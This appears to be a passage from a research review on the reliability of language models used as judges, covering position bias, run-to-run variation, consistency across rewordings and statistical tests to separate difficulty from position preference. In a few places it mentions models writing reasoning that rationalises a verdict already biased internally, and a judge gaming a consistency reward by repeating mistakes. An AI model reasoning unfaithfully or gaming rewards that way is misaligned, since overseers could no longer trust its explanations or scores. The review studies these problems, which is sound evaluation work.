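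They also examined the reasoning in cases where a judge chose the right design in one order and the flawed design in the other. In 85.5% of these cases (92.0% for Opus 4.6), the judge had correctly identified the added flaw when it chose the right design. They conclude that these choices were usually not lucky guesses. However, the judge may still have been justifying a choice it had already made. The two designs differ in little except the flaw, so a judge that already favoured the first design and looked for a reason would probably find the flaw.

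The evidence that reasoning helps a judge find the better answer is stronger than the evidence that it only defends a verdict the judge already favored, because turning on reasoning made judges right more often on pairs with a known answer. The evidence that reasoning defends an existing verdict comes mainly from selected examples and tests on small models, which show that reasoning can preserve an order effect but not how often it does.

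### Testing when the choice is made

A more direct test would ask a judge for one verdict before it reasons and another afterwards. Reasoning that uncovers real differences should often correct a wrong first verdict, while reasoning that mainly justifies the first choice should usually leave it unchanged. The test would need to show each pair in both orders and include some equally good pairs, to expose any remaining position preference.

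Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it chose an answer before reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. Models often wrote reasoning that supported a biased answer, and their internal activity partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. For judges, *Will the Judge Flip?* predicted position flips from internal activity with some success. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, its method ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. But it measured that activity after the judge had written a brief explanation, just before the verdict, so the result can't show whether the judge chose before reasoning.

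Changing how a judge reasons would test the cause more directly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), judges wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored and ranked the summaries from those notes without revising the notes. This made their verdicts less sensitive to misleading labels. The same method could test the effect of order if the judge wrote its notes on each answer without seeing the other. If swapping the answers then no longer changed the verdict, order must have been affecting how the judge gathered evidence, but if the verdict still changed, order would still be affecting how the judge weighed its notes.

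Comparing long and short explanations from the same model would be weaker evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that longer reasoning usually went with less bias, but models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate was unwelcome. Order can also affect length. Several judges that Ebadian and colleagues tested reasoned for longer when the original design came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

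## Inconsistency when the order stays the same

Researchers can run the same comparison many times to see how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. They can then change the wording of the prompt or the text to see what difference that makes.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

In June 2026, Yagubyan reported a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini. Each model judged pairs of answers to 29 questions and could call a tie. It judged every pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1, then ten more times at temperature 0.

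| Share of runs that departed from the judge's most common verdict | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median question, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Least stable question, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Average, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, a run matched the judge's most common verdict about 86% of the time. For both judges, the rates for individual questions imply that two runs on the same question disagreed about 18% of the time.

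Most of the variation came from a minority of questions. Each judge departed from its usual verdict in more than 20% of runs on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan calls questions "hard" because their verdicts varied the most, so the label can't show that difficulty causes the variation. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many pairs may not have had a better answer.

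GPT-4.1-mini, the newer judge, was no more consistent than GPT-4o-mini at choosing a winner, but its separate scores were more reliable. About 77% of the variation in its scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from differences between runs. For GPT-4o-mini, 58% came from differences between the answers.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in each run, so some of the variation could be position bias. If order alone decided the verdict on a question, about 38% of ten runs would give the less common verdict, on average. GPT-4.1-mini's departures at temperature 0 came from seven questions, where they averaged about 33%. Yagubyan attributes them to rounding and batching in the provider's computers, but if the order was also randomised at temperature 0, verdicts that depended on order would produce a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini's 2.8% is low enough that order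 could have decided only about two questions, so most of its variation at temperature 1 was probably random.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation, but it can take many runs. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs was needed to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were not always enough. The majority verdict can also be wrong, as it usually was for the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar.

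Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, with 20 runs for each judge and prompt. The most common verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But the new prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the changes may not be due to wording alone. The majority can also change by chance on a closely divided question.

### Repetition compared with harmless changes

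In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repetition and rewording separately. Their judges read an instruction and one response, rather than comparing two, and answered "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether the response met each requirement in a list. In one example, the instruction was to write two sentences without the letter "e". Human annotators had labelled all 653 requirements, from 141 instructions.

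The team ran each prompt five times at temperature 1 to measure the effect of repetition. They then measured the effect of harmless changes at temperature 0, altering either the prompt or the response. They rearranged or reformatted the parts of the prompt, and paraphrased the response or reorganised its content. Annotators checked that the new responses still deserved the same labels.

The table shows how often a verdict differed between two runs, or between the original and a changed version. Macro-F1 measures correctness and weights the three labels equally. A perfect score is 1.

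| Judge | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Same prompt repeated | Prompt changed | Response changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.592 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.616 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.607 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.637 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.585 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.603 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
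| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.518 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.569 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.598 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.529 | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.441 | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The two open models, Qwen and Llama, varied much more from run to run than the proprietary ones. They are also very small, so this is weak evidence about open models in general. Qwen's verdicts changed the least when the response changed, so a judge can vary a lot between runs at temperature 1 without being especially sensitive to wording.

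Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it didn't make them all more consistent. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts nearly five times as often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about twice as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate hardly changed. Reasoning may reduce consistency because at temperature 1 the model writes different reasoning each time, which can change its verdict on a borderline requirement. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

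For most of the proprietary judges, changing the prompt altered more verdicts than repeating it, even though the repeated runs used the higher temperature. The team didn't repeat the unchanged prompt at temperature 0, so some of the altered verdicts may reflect randomness. When a change to the prompt or response affected whether a verdict was correct, it corrected a mistake about as often as it introduced one.

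Most judges varied more from run to run on instructions with two requirements than on those with more. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may split the task into clearer parts, so the number of requirements is a poor measure of how ambiguous each decision is.

The benchmark also shows that consistency alone can mean little. The correct label was "yes" for 555 of the 653 requirements, or 85%. A judge that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent and more accurate overall than GPT-5.2 or either Claude model, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.31 because it would miss every failure.

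### Rewording critiques of conceptual arguments

Most of these requirements have a checkable answer. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on measuring how well models reason about philosophy, wanted to know whether consistency could help on questions without one. For example, people disagree about whether insects are conscious, but they can agree that a model should give the same answer to two versions of the question. If consistent models also reasoned better, developers could try to improve reasoning by training models to be consistent, without first settling the philosophical questions.

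His experiment in late 2025 used LMCA, the dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Each item pairs a short text that defends a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities and give it an overall score.

One position text gives an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05.

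Oesterheld had models make small changes to the wording of critiques and approved each of the 398 rewrites by hand. Judges scored each wording 20 to 40 times, with more samples for judges whose scores varied more. He compared the average scores, so his measure captures the effect of wording and not variation between runs.

### How the measure works

Suppose that *x* and *y* are the average scores a judge would give to the two wordings if it could score them endlessly. Oesterheld wanted to estimate (*x* − *y*)². Squaring the difference between two sample averages gives too high a figure, because chance alone will usually separate them a little. He therefore subtracted the amount that chance is expected to add:

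estimate = (difference between the sample averages)² − (variance of the first set of scores + variance of the second)/*n*

where *n* is the number of samples for each wording.

For example, a hypothetical judge might score each of two wordings 25 times, with averages of 0.62 and 0.56 and variances of 0.02 and 0.03. The squared difference between the averages is 0.0036, and the correction is (0.02 + 0.03)/25, or 0.002. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0016, so the estimated real difference is 0.04 instead of the observed 0.06.

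If the averages had been 0.60 and 0.58, the estimate would have been 0.0004 − 0.002, or −0.0016. A true squared difference can't be negative, but keeping negative estimates prevents the average over many critiques from being too high.

The last step is to divide by the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset, because otherwise a judge could appear consistent by giving everything almost the same score. If that variance is 0.08, the first estimate gives an inconsistency of 0.02. A judge that gives nearly every critique a score between 0.5 and 0.7 might have a variance of only 0.004, and the same estimate would give 0.4. Oesterheld notes that a judge could still lower its measured inconsistency by giving more extreme scores, such as 0 and 1.

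The measure treats the two wordings as equally good. But the experts' ratings include clarity, so a small change in wording could sometimes justify a small change in score. Even a perfect judge would then appear somewhat inconsistent.

### Better judges were slightly more consistent

Oesterheld compared inconsistency with judging error across 32 models, including nearly all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Judging error measures how often a model ranks two critiques of the same position differently from the expert, with larger penalties when the expert saw a larger gap between them.

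The correlation was 0.38 (p = 0.030), so models that made fewer mistakes tended to be more consistent. This modest relationship accounts for about 14% of the variation in inconsistency, and with only 32 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Models from the same company also resemble one another, so these 32 provide less evidence than independent judges would.

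The result excludes one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. With that model included, the correlation fell to 0.19 (p = 0.30). Oesterheld also calculated a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and not on how far apart they are. It was 0.36 without the outlier and 0.35 with it, and both p-values were just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The outlier therefore changes how strong the relationship appears more than it changes the evidence that the relationship exists.

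GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, and the narrow margin of error on its score makes luck an unlikely explanation. But its judging error was 0.173 in the ranking from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, the same as for random ratings. GPT-5, the best judge in that ranking, had an error of 0.080.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A commenter on Oesterheld's post raises the possibility that stronger models are both more accurate and more consistent because they are more capable in general. The commenter also reports from separate work that consistency across rewordings clearly rises with capability. If general capability explains both accuracy and consistency, making a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it a better judge.

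To test this more directly, Oesterheld kept the model the same and varied its prompt. He randomly chose the temperature and the combination of expert-written instructions and worked examples. He then checked whether prompts that made a model more consistent also made it more accurate.

| Model | Prompts tested | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 (p = 0.0095) | 0.28 (p = 0.0024) |
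| Claude 3 Haiku | 105 | 0.027 (p = 0.78) | 0.13 (p = 0.19) |

For GPT-5 Nano, there is good evidence of a weak relationship between accuracy and consistency. Temperature probably doesn't explain it, because temperature had no significant link with either. Both measurements were noisy, which tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is, so more samples might show a stronger one.

The results for Claude 3 Haiku are incomplete because Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could finish. The two correlations are too close to show that the models differ. Haiku was also a poor choice for detecting a link, because its judging error with a simple prompt was 0.168, hardly better than random, so differences between its prompts may have been mostly noise. GPT-5 Nano's error was only slightly lower, at 0.152. We can't learn much from either result about prompts for a strong judge.

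### Newer models on contested questions

These experiments give only indirect evidence that newer models are more consistent on questions without agreed answers, because Oesterheld related consistency to judging error, not to release date. Newer models usually make fewer errors on LMCA, so they should tend to be somewhat more consistent, but the correlation is too weak to predict whether a particular model will be more consistent than its predecessor. Also, although LMCA's subjects are contested, the experts gave fairly similar ratings to many critiques, so many of the judgments it tests are less contested.

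ACCoRD, a later benchmark described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), asks models directly about contested matters and tests whether their answers to related questions are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them alone. This is a broader kind of consistency than giving the same answer to two wordings, and it can be tested without knowing whether the claims are true.

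The best models remain well below a perfect ACCoRD score. The overall index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, but ACCoRD makes up only a fifth of it, so the rise could come mostly from models getting better at judging arguments and answering questions about decision theory. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will approach the limit on ACCoRD.

Other tests of logical consistency give conflicting results about the effect of model size. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions under several scoring rules. A consistent model should not eliminate an option under one rule after choosing it under another. Within a model family, larger models and those with added reasoning contradicted themselves less often.

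*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models could be less consistent than smaller ones. They were less likely to follow the rule that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The paper cautions that this doesn't make larger models worse at reasoning overall. Whether a newer or larger model counts as more consistent can therefore depend on which rule the test checks.

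### Consistent and wrong

Comparing two wordings can't reveal a mistake that affects both equally, just as swapping two answers can't reveal a preference for the longer one.

Claude Opus 4 gave the critique about Aunt Dahlia an overall score of 0.9, although the experts scored it at or near zero. If the model also gave a reworded version 0.9, its scores would be perfectly consistent but wrong by nearly the full range of the scale.

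*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows the same problem in a newer model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The team calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible scores, which removed random variation between runs. The ratings hardly changed when the team reworded the critiques. But the model gave an average score of 0.72 to 58 very weak critiques written by models, all of which the expert had rated at 0.1 or below. It gave 29% of them at least 0.9, compared with 10% of 42 equally weak critiques written by people.

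After training on expert ratings, the model no longer gave any of these weak critiques a score of 0.9 or more. Rewording still barely changed its ratings, so a test of consistency alone would have missed most of the improvement.

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, because two conflicting answers to the same question can't both be right. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models' probability estimates and found that persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of error. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, but accepts that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty. A judge rewarded only for consistency could earn the reward by repeating the same mistake.

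## Measurements that would separate difficulty from position preference

A statistical model fitted to many swapped pairs can estimate a judge's position preference separately from the quality of the answers. This helps explain why verdicts changed, which counting the changes cannot do.

### A position term for each judge

Zhang and colleagues built such a model, BayesJudge, for pairs that both people and LLM judges have compared. Each pair has a preference θ, which is positive when answer A is better, and each judge has a position term β. When A comes first, the natural log of the odds that the judge picks A over B is 2θ + 2β. When B comes first, it is 2θ − 2β. Adding the two values cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. A third quantity controls how often a pair produces ties, but it cancels out of these odds because it affects A and B equally.

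Judges normally return a verdict rather than a probability, so the method has to estimate β from many pairs. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval collection. Three judges, all at temperature 0, answered with a single letter that stood for the first summary, the second, or a tie. A negative β means the judge favours the second summary.

| Judge | β | Later answer picked when two are equal | Pairs where it picked the earlier answer twice | Pairs where it picked the later answer twice |
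|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

The percentages are calculated from β and exclude ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the later summary both times on about 79% of pairs, although it is a newer model than GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly depended on the position of the right answer, so its MMLU result was a poor predictor of its behaviour as a judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38 between the two positions. If it favoured neither position and the pairs were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, yet Zhang and colleagues describe the model as effectively free of position bias.

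The ranking of the three judges is more reliable than the sizes of the estimates. In this model, pairs on which a judge picks the first answer both times are e^(4β) times as common as pairs on which it picks the second both times. The counts alone therefore give a β of −0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, almost the same as the published figure, and −1.67 for Haiku, which is closer to zero than the published figure. In a test with simulated judges, the method estimated a β of 1.40 for a judge whose true value was 2.0.

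BayesJudge also has no term for discrimination, so it gives all judges the same θ for a pair, as if they all detected the difference in quality equally well. A judge that often misses the difference will reverse more verdicts than the model predicts, and the model can fit the extra reversals only by making β larger. That may be why Haiku's published estimate is so far from the one its counts imply.

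### Estimating the reliability of one verdict

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, included the missing term. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A are

*aq* + *t* + *c*

plus random error. Here *q* is the preference that the whole panel of judges shares for A, *a* is the judge's discrimination, *t* is its general tendency to pick A, and *c* is the shift when the order or the grading criteria change. They used the model to predict when a panel's majority verdict is wrong without looking at the answer key. Their risk score rises when the panel's preference is unclear, when a judge's probability is uncertain or doesn't fit the prediction from the other judges, and when a change of order or criteria should move the probabilities a long way.

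On Chatbot Arena votes, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human choice on 34.3% of pairs. The disagreement rate was 19.5% in the half of pairs with the lowest risk scores, and 22.2% in the half selected using the best of four simpler scores. In one example, all 17 judges agreed on the wrong answer, but the pair ranked at the top for sensitivity to order.

It is less clear that the order changes produced the improvement. On MMLU, where the data contained only one order, the risk score also beat the simpler ones, with an error rate of 6.2% in the safest half against 7.9%. The sensitivity measure also doesn't directly record whether a verdict flipped on a particular pair. Ba and colleagues estimate one set of shifts for each judge and apply it to every pair, so a pair's sensitivity depends on how close the panel's estimated preference is to the point where the verdict would flip.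 This can identify a close pair, but it can't show whether the judges missed an error or the answers are equally good. Because *q* also comes from the judges, *a* measures how strongly a judge follows the panel, not how well it detects real quality.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires known answers, because a judge can agree with itself and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each person asked each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Models were more often right when they agreed with themselves, but the rank correlations between self-agreement and accuracy were only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers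 were wrong. It was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the study still gives a reason not to use repeatability to decide which comparisons are easy. Part of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%.

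Agreement between different companies' models has the same weakness. On the 14 shared questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times. Their general preferences for certain letters would have produced about five matches. Ding calls this comparison exploratory, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

### Judging and reporting the judgment

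A verdict could also change when the model turns its judgment into a letter or a number. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

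The team traced which internal connections most affected the verdict. Rating prompts and yes-or-no prompts relied on many of the same components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each format. To test whether the shared components encoded the judgment, the team copied their activity from a prompt that deserved a top rating into a prompt that would normally produce a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the label positive on at least 99% of pairs in three tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so on 97% of pairs in a sentence-similarity task but on about 5% or fewer in the other four tasks.

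Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency arises mainly in the final, format-specific stage. The Qwen2.5-7B results support this well. Where the transfer failed, the final stage may have blocked a sound judgment, or the "shared" activity may itself have depended on the format, a possibility the paper acknowledges. The study did not change the order of answers, so it can't locate the source of position bias. But it gives a reason to test two possible sources separately, since order could affect the model's evaluation of each answer or only the letter it writes.

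### A test with known answers and equal answers

A decisive test would give the same items to at least three successive models from one company, all from the same price tier. It would need four kinds of pair.

| Pair | How to make it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | One answer is correct and the other contains a planted error, at four levels from obvious to subtle | Whether the judge finds a real difference |
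| Ambiguous | Experts check both answers carefully and still disagree or call them equal | What happens without an agreed answer |
| Equal but reworded | Both answers have the same content in different words | Position preference when quality is equal |
| Identical | The same text appears twice | Position preference when there is nothing to tell apart |

Researchers should set the difficulty levels before the judges see the pairs, for example by measuring how many experts find each error within ten minutes. Using the judges' own disagreements to set the levels would repeat the circularity in the early studies. A person or a model from another company should write the errors, since a judge might be unusually good or bad at recognising errors it wrote itself.

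Greater ability can't help a judge choose between identical texts, just as it can't help with the nonsense questions in the multiple-choice tests. Swapping two copies of one text leaves the prompt unchanged, so the first-shown share is useful here and the flip rate isn't. The reworded pairs check whether exact repetition triggers a habit that the judge doesn't show elsewhere, such as always writing "A". If a judge favours the first position equally on both kinds of pair, the preference probably applies to ordinary close comparisons too.

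Every pair of different texts should appear in both orders. The labels should also be swapped, so that the first answer is sometimes "B" and the second "A", to separate a preference for position from a preference for a letter. Two orders and two sets of labels make four prompts per pair, and each should be run about five times to measure random variation.

The reasoning setting must stay the same across releases. The simplest choice is to run every model once with reasoning off and once with a fixed allowance, and to record how much reasoning each one writes, since Claude Opus 5 often wrote none even at its highest effort setting. The main runs should force a choice, which shows position preference most clearly. A second set should allow ties, because forced choices can't show how often a judge considers two answers equal.

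To test whether difficulty causes flips, the researchers could also repeat the known-answer pairs with a correct solution in the prompt. The two answers would stay the same, so fewer flips would mean that the judge's difficulty in finding the right answer had caused some of them. The exception is if the solution also changes how strongly the judge favours a position, which the researchers can check by running the pairs of identical answers with and without a solution.

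The analysis can use the logistic rule. Let *d* be how much better the correct answer looks to the judge at a given level of difficulty, and *b* the bonus for coming first, both measured relative to random noise. Then

log-odds of picking the correct answer when it comes first = *d* + *b*

log-odds of picking it when it comes second = *d* − *b*

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so *d* is 1.3 and *b* is 0.9. In practice, researchers would fit all the pairs at one level together, since five runs of a single pair are too few for a useful estimate. They should also allow *b* to vary between pairs, because some judges favour the first answer on one pair and the second on another.

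### Equal items and equal accuracy

Suppose a company's older judge has a *d* of 1 and a *b* of 1 on moderately hard pairs, and consider two hypothetical successors. One detects the difference better but keeps the same position preference. The other has no position preference but detects the difference no better than the older judge.

| Judge | *d* | *b* | Accuracy, same pairs | Flip rate, same pairs | Flip rate where accuracy is 69% | First-shown share, identical answers |
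|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older judge | 1 | 1 | 69% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Successor with better discrimination | 2 | 1 | 84% | 29% | 50% | 73% |
| Successor without a position preference | 1 | 0 | 73% | 39% | 43% | 50% |

Both successors flip less often than the older judge on the same pairs. The successor that kept its position preference improves more, so comparing flip rates on those pairs alone would wrongly make it look less biased than the other successor.

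Comparing the judges at matched accuracy separates difficulty from position preference. When the researchers give the first successor harder pairs until its accuracy falls to 69%, its flip rate returns to 50%. The second successor flips on 43% of pairs at that accuracy. All of those flips come from noise, since its verdicts change just as often when the prompt is repeated unchanged. Matching accuracy also avoids ceiling effects, because every judge has the same room for errors.

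Researchers should match whole difficulty levels rather than hand-pick the pairs a judge got wrong. A judge that flips is always wrong in one order, so selecting its errors would also select its flips. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the pairs to find the right level and the other half to measure flips.

Both comparisons are necessary. Testing on the same items tells someone who wants to use the newer judge on today's work how it performs, and matching accuracy shows whether the preference behind the flips has changed. If *d* and *b* both double from one release to the next, the judge may have become less random while its position preference stayed the same size relative to the differences it detects.

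### Which results would support which explanation

Limited ability would be the main cause if verdict changes from swapping the answers fell with each release on pairs where the correct answer is known, and nearly disappeared when the prompt included a correct solution. In that case, a model shown two identical answers should also pick the first close to 50% of the time. At matched accuracy, swapping the answers should change verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt does.

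If judges have a standing position preference, the share of verdicts favouring the first of two identical answers would differ from 50% in every release. At matched accuracy, swapping the answers would still change more verdicts than repeating the same comparison, and the judge would keep favouring the same position after the labels changed. If the judge favoured the letter "A" instead, better labels might remove the preference without any change to the model.

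Ambiguity would best explain the flips if they were concentrated on pairs that experts could not settle, stayed about as common on those pairs from one release to the next, and mostly became ties when the judge was allowed to declare one.

Real models will probably show a mixture. If *d* rises over three releases while *b* stays at 1, greater ability explains why flips became rarer, and position preference helps explain the flips that remain. A fall in *b* on identical answers, with the same labels and reasoning setting, would be the clearest evidence that the preference itself had weakened.

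### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose that the older model flips on 16% of pairs and the newer one on 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs per judge is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flip rates. This gives 255, and a slightly more exact formula gives 258, so about 260 independent pairs per judge would be enough. Telling 16% from 12% would take almost 1,200.

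The test needs that many pairs at each level of difficulty. JudgeBench has 350 in total, so splitting it into four equal levels would leave about 88 per level and less than a 40% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 8%. Repeated runs make the result for each pair more precise, but they don't add independent pairs. Many comparisons built from the same few questions, as in MT-Bench, don't add them either. If both models judge the same pairs, a paired analysis often needs fewer.

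With four prompts per pair and five runs per prompt, 260 pairs require 5,200 judgments per model at each level and reasoning setting, far fewer than Norman and colleagues collected.

### What averaging over both orders can't supply

Someone who only needs a fair ranking might skip this diagnosis and average the verdicts from both orders. Averaging the log-odds in the two orders, *d* + *b* and *d* − *b*, gives *d*, which removes the position preference. Averaging verdicts is also fair when the answers are equal, because the position preference favors each answer once and each wins half the time.

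But if a judge misses the error in a wrong answer, the difference it detects between the two answers, *d*, is zero, and averaging gives a tie however many times the comparison runs. If the judge favors the wrong answer for its confident style, *d* is negative, and averaging makes the wrong verdict more stable.

Averaged verdicts also understate the difference a biased judge detects between two answers, as *OSCAR* proved. For example, suppose a judge has a *d* of 0.4 and a *b* of 3. This position preference is slightly weaker than Claude Haiku 4.5's counts imply, and it favors the first answer instead of the second. The judge picks the better answer 97% of the time when that answer comes first and 7% when it comes second, an average of 52%. Without the position preference, it would pick the better answer 60% of the time. If every pair had the same *d*, the biased judge would need almost six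 times as many comparisons as the unbiased one to establish which system was better with the same confidence.

The cancellation also depends on both answers getting the same bonus. If coming first adds *b*₁ to answer A but *b*₂ to answer B, the average log-odds are

*d* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2

Some bias could remain after running both orders if a long answer gains more from coming first than a short one does. This bias would look exactly like a real preference for the longer answer, and more runs in both orders would not remove it.
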